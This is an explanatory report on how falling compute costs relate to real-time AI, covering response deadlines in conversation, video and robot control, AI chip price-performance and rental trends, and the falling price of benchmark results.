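# Falling compute costs and real-time AI, from image generation to robot control

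## What real time means for an AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system works in real time when it delivers each output before someone or something needs it. A voice assistant has to reply before the silence grows awkward, and a robot catching a ball has to close its hand before the ball goes past. Whether a system can do this depends on its compute, the arithmetic operations used to train and run it, and on the machines that carry them out. Compute has become much cheaper, and AI systems have meanwhile begun to talk, draw and move at roughly human pace. Cheaper compute is part of the reason, but a lower price per operation does not by itself shorten the wait for any single answer.

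In engineering, "real time" means that a system must produce its results by a deadline. *Real-Time Computing* (Shin and Ramanathan, 1994) counts a computation as correct only if it gives the right result at the right time. A brake controller that detects a locked wheel after the car has begun to spin has failed, even if its reading is accurate. The encyclopedia article *Real-Time Systems* (2008) classes any system without a deadline as non-real-time, even if its users would like a fast response. By that test, a factory controller that has two seconds to make each decision is a real-time system, but a chatbot that drafts a long document overnight with no set deadline is not.

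The application determines the deadline. Shin and Ramanathan give the example of an air-defence system that must destroy a missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. Its designers derive a deadline for each subtask from that limit, such as 0.2 seconds to identify the missile. Shin and Ramanathan call a deadline hard if missing it can be catastrophic, firm if a late result is merely useless, and soft if a late result loses its value gradually. A video player that drops a frame has missed a soft deadline. The guidance computer of Apollo 11's lunar module also missed a soft deadline when it could not keep up with the data from its landing radar.

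A schedule that finishes all the work sooner can still miss a deadline. Shin and Ramanathan show two ways of dividing six tasks between two processors. One finishes everything by time 26 but misses a task's deadline at time 16. The other takes until time 31 but meets every deadline, so it is the only acceptable choice.

### Deadlines in conversation, video and robotics

People in conversation typically leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds (ms) between turns, according to Levinson and Torreira's *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015). The gap varies by language, but *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) found that speakers of all ten languages it compared keep silences short. Their average gap before answering a yes-or-no question was 208 ms, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language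 conversations*, with Japanese speakers at 7 ms and Danish speakers at 469 ms. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022), in *From text to talk*, found a mean gap of 59 ms across 24 languages, with 46% of turns beginning slightly before the previous one had ended. They counted every change of speaker in two-person talk, not just answers to questions, which may account for some of the difference.

These gaps are shorter than the time a person needs to prepare even one word, which Levinson and Torreira give as 600 ms or more. People manage this by starting to prepare before the other speaker finishes. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) describes a quiz experiment in which participants answered about 300 ms sooner when the decisive clue came early in the question. A system with a 200 ms deadline can therefore compute for longer than 200 ms if it can begin before the other speaker stops. A machine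 that waits for silence has to fit all its computation into the gap, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld estimate that social robots that switch between listening and talking will be behind about half the time. The deadline is soft, though, and problems start at around 700 ms. Levinson and Torreira report that pauses of that length tend to accompany refusals and other unwelcome answers.

Video has stricter time limits. The International Telecommunication Union's television standard *Image parameter values for high dynamic range television* (2025) lists frame rates from 24 to 120 a second. Ordinary cameras and films mostly use 24 to 60, which leaves 42 ms for each frame at 24 frames a second and 17 ms at 60. A system that generates frames at the playback rate can play them without stuttering. Someone who only watches will not mind if the stream runs five seconds behind, but someone who steers a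 character through the scene will, so interactive video has a deadline for the response as well as for each frame.

Robots have several deadlines at once, and the ones closest to the motors are hard. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes a robot arm that takes 1,000 commands a second. Sending data over the network, running the control program and processing on the arm must together take less than 1 ms, according to Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements*. The arm discards any command that arrives late and stops after discarding 20 in a row.

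The large models that now control many robots work far more slowly. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) puts most of these models at 3 to 10 runs a second, or hertz (Hz), while industrial controllers require 500 Hz or more. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists published delays from about 100 ms for π0, a widely used VLA, to about 330 ms for WorldVLA. These figures also depend on the chip, and the same model can run much faster on better hardware. Builders also compensate for slow models by having them predict a sequence of movements in each run, or by putting faster, simpler layers underneath them. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot company Figure, describes a humanoid with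 one layer that reasons slowly about goals, another that sets joint positions 200 times a second, and a third that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

How fast the large model itself needs to be is less settled. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calls 10 Hz acceptable and 100 Hz high-performance, but it chose those numbers by comparison with camera frame rates and did not test what a robot could do at each. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how delay affects a simulated robot arm working on moving objects. It inserted artificial delays before each new set of movements and counted successes over 200 attempts per setting. With almost stationary objects, a 200 ms delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. With objects moving at 10 centimetres a second, a 100 ms delay cut success at setting a bowl on a plate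 from 71.5% to 40.5%, while success at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%.

This is largely because the bowl has to land within about 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate travels 2 centimetres in 200 ms. The same arm with the same model would have almost no deadline if the plate were still. The rates in the table below are conventions or design figures that serve as rough guides, and a particular task may need a faster rate or tolerate a slower one.

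| Output | Usual rate | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in conversation | once per turn | about 200 ms; 700 ms or more can suggest an unwelcome answer | Levinson and Torreira |
| Video frame | 24 to 60 a second | 42 to 17 ms | ITU |
| New movements from a VLA | 10 to 100 a second | 100 to 10 ms | Jiang and colleagues |
| Joint positions of a humanoid | 200 a second | 5 ms | Figure |
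| Low-level command to a robot arm | 1,000 a second | under 1 ms | Franka Robotics |

### Models and the chips that run them

Nearly all these systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers a network multiplies by are its parameters. Training finds good values for them by adjusting them a little at a time over a vast number of examples. It can take weeks, and no one is waiting for a reply. Inference means running the trained model on a new input, and the deadlines above apply only to inference.

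The model π0 is small by current standards. It has 2.7 billion parameters: 0.4 billion in the part that processes images, 2 billion in a language model that combines the images with the instruction, and 0.3 billion in the part that produces movements.

How long a run takes depends largely on the chip's arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth. The work in a run is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, and arithmetic speed is measured in FLOP per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. It matters because the arithmetic units can hold only a tiny part of a model at a time, so the chip has to fetch the rest from memory on every run.

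π0 takes up about 5 gigabytes, based on figures from Jiang and colleagues. Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots, moves 270 gigabytes a second, so it would need 19 ms to read the model once. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, moves about 1,000 gigabytes a second and would need 5 ms. Nvidia's B100, a data-centre chip, moves 8,000 gigabytes a second and would need well under 1 ms. Faster arithmetic would not shorten any of these times. The roofline model, a common way to estimate run time, uses either the arithmetic time or the memory-traffic time, whichever is longer.

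### Price, throughput and latency

A system's latency is the wait from an input to the output that depends on it, and its throughput is the number of outputs it produces per second. People often call a system "faster" when it has become cheaper or serves more users, even if its latency has not changed. Suppose a company runs 167 chips, each of which rents for $3.60 an hour and takes ten seconds to make an image. Together the chips make about 1,000 images a minute, at one cent each. If the rent falls by half, an image costs half a cent, but a user still waits ten seconds for it. If the company instead rents twice as many chips, it makes about 2,000 images a minute, and the wait is still ten seconds. In this example, latency would fall only if each individual image took less time to make.

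Lowering the price of a request can increase its latency. For example, operators often process several users' requests together, called batching, which lowers the cost of each request but usually lengthens its delay.

Jiang and colleagues calculated how the same problem affects a robot that sends camera images over a 4G mobile network to a distant data centre. Each answer takes 273 ms to come back. The robot receives 3.7 answers a second if it waits for each one before sending the next images, and 50.5 if it keeps sending without waiting. Sending without waiting raises throughput almost fourteenfold, but each answer is still based on images that are 273 ms old.

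That staleness can lower the success rate more than a low request rate does. Wen and colleagues compared several computing arrangements on the bowl-and-plate task, each at its best settings, with the plate moving at 7.5 centimetres a second. The success rate was 82.0% with a shared server that answered in 43 ms but accepted only five requests a second from each robot, and 41.5% with a cloud server that had a latency of 218 ms but no cap on requests.

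The rate at which a robot moves also doesn't reveal its latency. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running VLAs, tested an arm that made 25 movements at 20 a second and then paused to wait for the next 25. Between the fastest computer and the slowest, the delay per request grew about 33-fold, from 111 ms to 3,653 ms, but the average number of movements per second fell only from 17.7 to 5.0. Even in the best case, the arm worked for 1.25 seconds from a single view of the scene, which is fine if a cup is standing on a table but far too long if it is rolling.

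### Where cheaper compute goes

When compute gets cheaper, a developer with a fixed budget can run a larger model, run the same model more often, or let it compute for longer on each answer, which is called "thinking" in language models. A larger model or a longer computation may well give a better answer, but it uses up time that the cheaper hardware could have saved. Running the model more often helps a single user only if each run also finishes sooner. If the extra runs go to other users, the company can serve more customers, but response times stay the same.

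Jiang and colleagues estimate that π0 could run 19 times a second on Jetson Thor and 314 times a second on a B100. A developer could use the faster chip to make the robot react faster or to run a larger model. A version with 81 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as π0, would run 9.6 times a second on the B100, so the robot would react more slowly than it did with π0 on Jetson Thor. Adding computation to the same model would slow it less. π0 produces its movements by refining random noise over ten passes through part of its network, and raising that to 50 passes would make the whole run take 2.15 times as long. All of these are estimates of the best speed the hardware allows. A carefully tuned program on an RTX 4090 reached between 73% and 83% of the predicted speed.

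Developers can also use cheaper compute for extra training that produces a smaller or faster model, which reduces the delay at inference. For example, they can train a model to reproduce the outputs of a larger, slower one.

Cheaper compute brings a system into real time only if someone uses the saving to shorten each run, the run becomes short enough for the task, and delay was the obstacle in the first place. A faster chip would not fix failures that occur even without delay. Wen and colleagues found such failures when they tested GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, with no delay and a plate that barely moved. When they varied the plate's starting position, the model set the bowl down correctly in only 56% of attempts, against 93.5% for π0.5, a successor to π0.

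## How fast AI chips are getting cheaper

The price-performance of AI chips, meaning the peak operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Other estimates are as low as 30%, mostly because researchers count different chips and kinds of arithmetic. However, the cost of renting existing chips has recently gone up.

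### How researchers measure price-performance

Most studies, including Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, use a chip's purchase price and leave out the electricity, cooling and buildings it needs. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI models. Even their purchase prices are hard to establish, because Nvidia, the largest maker, usually publishes no retail price for its best data-centre chips, and big customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 chips but had to leave about a third of them out of their price calculations.

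A chip can handle numbers of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the operations it can do per second. Nvidia has advertised a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares the 16-bit speed of a 2016 chip with the 4-bit speed of a 2024 chip. The smaller format accounts for a factor of about four. A feature that skips zeros, which only some programs can use, accounts for another factor of two, so the gain without either is closer to 130-fold. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the shift to smaller formats can't go on much longer because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

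Nearly all estimates use the peak speed on the maker's specification sheet. Nvidia calculates that speed at a clock rate the chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Real programs run slower, and how much slower depends on the software, the memory and the connections between chips.

Average performance per dollar also depends on how much weight each chip gets. If buyers spend $9 billion on a chip that delivers one unit of performance per dollar and $1 billion on a chip that delivers five, the simple average of the two chips is three units per dollar. But the buyers got 14 billion units for their $10 billion, or 1.4 units per dollar.

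### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI weights chips by spending, as in the second calculation. For each quarter, it adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. To put different number formats on one scale, it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so 1,000 operations on 16-bit numbers score the same as 2,000 on 8-bit numbers.

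By this measure, a dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the 12 quarters rises 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means price-performance doubles every 1.7 years.

The improvement was uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only about 6% a year, because most spending went on Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200, which Epoch AI treats as one product. Their price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia then began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, a chip with 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. A typical mix of chips bought in mid-2025 delivered about twice as much performance per dollar as one bought a year earlier. Because the trend covers only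 one big change of generation, 49% is a poor guide to any single year.

The prices used for Google's and Amazon's chips make them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Both companies design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices include its own profit, which is usually much larger than those partners' margins. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. The two chips accounted for about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and without them that quarter's average performance per dollar would be only about 6% lower. Epoch AI groups Google's other chips with those of several other makers, so the full effect on the average is probably somewhat larger.

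### Why earlier estimates were lower

In an earlier Epoch AI analysis of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year. After five years, a dollar would buy about 7.3 times as much computing performance at the newer rate and about 4.1 times as much at the older one. The newer rate is uncertain, and the ends of its 90% interval would give multiples of 4.7 and 12.6.

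Much of the gap comes from the method. The older analysis counted each GPU model once, regardless of how many were sold, and measured speed at 32-bit precision. In 2017 Nvidia started adding circuits that speed up the 16-bit matrix multiplications in neural networks, and a 32-bit measure captures little of that gain. Epoch AI also checked 91 chips that had 16-bit figures and found a doubling time of 2.3 years, which was not significantly different from the main result. But the 95% interval ran from 1.7 to 3.6 years, which barely includes the newer rate.

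The measured rate also depends on which chips are counted. Among 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train AI models, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that this rate was faster partly because laboratories chose better chips over time, not because the hardware itself improved faster. Weighting by spending is meant to include such switches, because it tracks what buyers get for their money.

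Hardware progress may not have sped up much. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also a gain of about 49% a year over the nine years between them. Two chips are limited evidence, but they suggest Epoch AI's newer measure would have shown fast growth before 2023 as well.

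Del Sozzo and colleagues get a figure in between. They looked only at Nvidia's data-centre chips and found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year from 2007 to 2025. They compare this with a rate of 30% from Epoch AI's 2023 and 2024 studies, which covered about 170 varied devices. They argue that such a broad sample gives too much weight to hardware that few people use for AI.

| Estimate | What it measures | Weighting | Gain per dollar each year | Doubling time |
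|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 32-bit arithmetic, 470 GPUs | each model once | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia data-centre chips | each model once | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | operations times bits, 24 AI chips | by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | memory bandwidth, Nvidia data-centre chips | each model once | 8% | 9 years |

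### Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly

The last row of the table matters for real-time systems because many models spend much of each run waiting for data from memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by 62% a year and their memory bandwidth by 23%. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 11 times as fast in five years, but memory only 2.8 times as fast. A chip five years newer can therefore do about four times as many operations for each byte it fetches, so a program that kept the older chip's arithmetic units busy may leave the newer chip's idle.

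Even that growth depended on high-bandwidth memory, which is faster and more expensive than the memory in ordinary graphics cards. Nvidia began using it in 2016, and the fastest chip of that generation could move 732 gigabytes a second, compared with 333 for the fastest chip of the previous generation.

The higher cost of this memory raises chip prices. Bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 46% more bandwidth after five years, compared with 5.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Among the fastest chips of each year, bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 6% a year, because bandwidth rose by 30% a year while launch prices rose by 23%. High-bandwidth memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI, and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

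These figures are for individual chips at their launch prices, which Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation. Doing so would slightly raise the gains per dollar for both arithmetic and bandwidth.

### More chips and cheaper chips

The amount of AI compute companies buy has grown much faster than performance per dollar, mainly because they spend more. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose almost 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Together, these increases multiplied the compute bought per quarter by about 40.

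This growth has continued, though more slowly than at first. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

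Epoch AI usually gives total capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the total had passed 15 million by January 2026. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that it had roughly tripled during 2025. The total includes chips that owners have not yet installed or have already retired, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Most of the underlying estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two.

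Computing capacity can grow because companies buy more chips or because each chip is more powerful. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. These figures don't include what Google paid, so we can't tell from them whether it also got more computing power per dollar.

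Peak arithmetic speed can also understate how much new hardware helps some uses. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The agent estimate accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips, but it measures throughput, not latency.

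### Rental prices have gone up

Many developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis introduced a rental index based on surveys of cloud providers and their customers, and wrote that trying to rent a large group of chips had become like trying to buy drugs.

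Short-term rents have risen as well. The trading platform Ornn put the H100's rental price at $3.28 an hour on September 7, 2026, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 1, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

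Reported rents vary a good deal by source. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean rents had fallen since September, because Ornn's own price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days.

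At Ornn's prices, a dollar spent renting an H100 bought 18% less compute in September than in August, because the rent rose and the chip's speed did not change. Price-performance can improve at the same time, because it rises when buyers move to newer chips that offer more compute for the money. The rent of an existing chip depends on demand, and companies that could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to H100s instead.

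Renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000 for a year of continuous use, close to the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives as the chip's purchase price in 2025. The rent also covers the server, the electricity and the building, so a cheaper chip would lower only part of the bill.

Moving to a newer chip can save money, even at high rents. Ornn's price for a B200, a Blackwell chip, was $6.75 an hour in September, about 2.1 times the price of an H100. A developer whose model ran three times as fast on the B200 would pay about 31% less for each run. If the model ran only 1.5 times as fast, each run would cost 37% more, although it would finish sooner.

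## Why the price of a given AI result falls faster than the price of chips

The price of an AI result, such as a correct answer to a hard science question, has fallen much faster than the price of chips. Epoch AI measured a 49% yearly gain in price-performance, which means a fixed amount of computation costs about a third less each year. The price of reaching a given score on several AI tests has recently fallen by 80% to 90% a year. Most of the difference comes from better models and software, which need less computation for the same result, and some comes from competition. Lower prices don't necessarily make answers arrive sooner.

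### How researchers measure the price of a result

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the million tokens. The median listed price for a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The price fell roughly fourfold each year, but the models also improved a great deal, so this rate doesn't measure how the price of a given result changed.

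To measure how fast the price of a given AI result falls, researchers pick a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Adamczewski (2025) did this for Epoch AI with six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. On one of them, GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4 scored 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens when it was released in March 2023. In May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 39% for $0.13. A line fitted to the successive record-low prices for matching GPT-4's score falls about 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and score levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

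The price of a token is not the price of an answer, because some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, which they took from archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They also used OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software faults. For each benchmark they fitted this equation:

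log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price among models with the same score. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. For GPQA Diamond, c is about −1.67 in natural logarithms, so the price falls 5.3-fold a year.

The main estimates cover only models on the price-performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about score and price would have had no reason to choose it.

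### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Prices can fall because models need less computation, because computation gets cheaper, or because sellers accept smaller profits. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. Shrinking profits should therefore explain little of the fall in these prices. After dividing out the fall in hardware costs, the researchers were left with a price drop of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

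| Benchmark | All models on the frontier | Open models on the frontier | Open models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

*Factor by which the price falls each year, with 90% intervals, from Gundlach and colleagues.*

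The hardware adjustment assumes that a fixed amount of computation gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Using Epoch AI's newer rate would lower the result for GPQA Diamond only from 3.2 to 3.1. The effect of competition is much less certain. Dividing the first column by the second puts it at a factor of about 1.2 a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mathematics problems, and there is no obvious reason for competition to depend so much on the subject of the test.

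"Algorithms" here means whatever remains after the other two causes. It includes better training data, distillation (training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the threefold figure for relying on two benchmarks, few open models and a short period, but gives it half the weight in its own estimate of algorithmic progress. The figure is at least plausible, since an earlier study of 231 language models, which the same paper cites, found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard fell about 2.7-fold a year.

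The threefold figure also describes only the best offers on the market. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model with a GPQA Diamond score, the price at a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. They suggest that many developers had other goals, such as low latency or abilities that the benchmark does not test.

The price fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. At those rates, a result that costs $1 today would cost 3 cents in a year in the highest band and 59 cents in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues think distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the more capable models most.

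The time since a model first reached a score probably matters too, since models have usually reached the high scores only recently. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium for it.

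### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are much lower than Epoch AI's 9-fold to 900-fold because Epoch AI measured the price of tokens instead of whole tests, covered an earlier period, and included far fewer models.

The difference between measuring prices per token and per test probably explains only a little. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its token-price trends because they write much more text. It also checked six of the trends against the cost of whole evaluations, and the yearly rates differed by at most a factor of two. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, the cost of matching GPT-4's score fell from about 60 cents a task in June 2023 to 0.14 cents in mid-2025. Across all score levels, the cost halved about every two months, a 64-fold fall each year, although other ways of fitting the trend give yearly falls from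 33-fold to almost 150-fold.

A slowdown in price declines during 2025 could explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI's prices end early that year and the two datasets overlap by less than a year. In Epoch AI's data, the fastest declines began after January 2024, and leaving out everything before then raised the median price decline from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. This does not quite fit Gundlach and colleagues' suggestion that prices might have fallen unusually fast in the market's first years.

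The small number of models probably explains the most extreme rates. Epoch AI's whole dataset has 36 distinct prices, and some trends rest on only four. One of the steepest trends tracks the price of reaching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, when Phi 4 matched it. The fitted line extrapolates this fall of about 60-fold in seven months to almost 900-fold a year, though nobody observed a fall that large over a full year. A single cheap model released a few months earlier or later could have changed the rate considerably.

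### Evidence from 2026

Epoch AI has since published a new estimate based on the cost of a whole answer. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The rate was 7-fold to 10-fold for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. In one example from Roodman and Bye, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model from the same company, matched that score for $0.0004 a question. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a separate calculation from cost-per-task data, found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year earlier.

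Studies of the whole market find much slower falls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines thousands of benchmark scores into one scale of ability and estimates how list prices changed for models at the same point on it. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of this decline came from new models that were better than the old ones at about the same price. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, and those prices fell by only 7% a year. Between January and July 2026, the price at a given ability did not fall.

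*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of a given AI result fell 71% a year from February 2024 to October 2026. The estimate gives more weight to models that people use more, and Zhu found in a smaller sample that such weighting makes the measured fall steeper.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | lowest price per token for a fixed score | 2021–2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
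| Roodman and Bye | lowest cost per question for a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | lowest cost of a whole test for a fixed score | 2024–2025 | about 5-fold to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | list price per token at fixed ability and speed, weighted by use | 2024–2026 | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | list price per token at fixed ability, all listings | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |

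The bottom two rows describe the prices of models in general, while the top three follow the cheapest way to get one result. This difference can't fully explain the gap between the rates, because in Zhu's data even the price of the cheapest model above the January 2025 median ability fell by only 37% a year. However, Zhu measured the price of tokens, whereas Roodman and Bye measured the price of answers, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task had fallen, and Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record-low costs, so the two results may both be right.

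Prices started falling again in the second half of 2026. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026). By early September, the average price firms paid per token was 41% lower than in March, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). Part of that fall may reflect firms moving to cheaper models. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, also reported steep falls in several token price indexes, but warned that none of them covers the whole market. H100 rents rose over much of the same year, so token prices can fall even while chips cost more to rent.

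A cheaper model may match an expensive one on some tasks and fall well short on others. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's top model from 11 weeks earlier, on 23 benchmarks. Luna cost a fifth as much per token at launch, and did better on 9 benchmarks and worse on 14. On a test of recalling details from long documents, it scored 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%. After the July cut, Luna cost 4% of GPT-5.5's launch price, but the price of an equally good result had fallen much less for someone who needed to search long documents.

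### The best models have become more expensive to use

Gundlach and colleagues also found that, while old results got cheaper, the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. These rates are rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. The newer models were larger and generated much longer reasoning. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

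Some of the progress on benchmarks came from spending more on each answer. Among models on the price-performance frontier, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed. On the other two benchmarks, progress slowed by less than a fifth.

Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the high cost of a new result may not last long, contrary to the view that long reasoning imposes a lasting cost on every use. At the initial rate of decline that Roodman and Bye measured, a result that costs $10 when a model first achieves it would cost about 13 cents a year later. But a user who always wants the best available model will keep paying the higher price, because a newer model will be the best by then.

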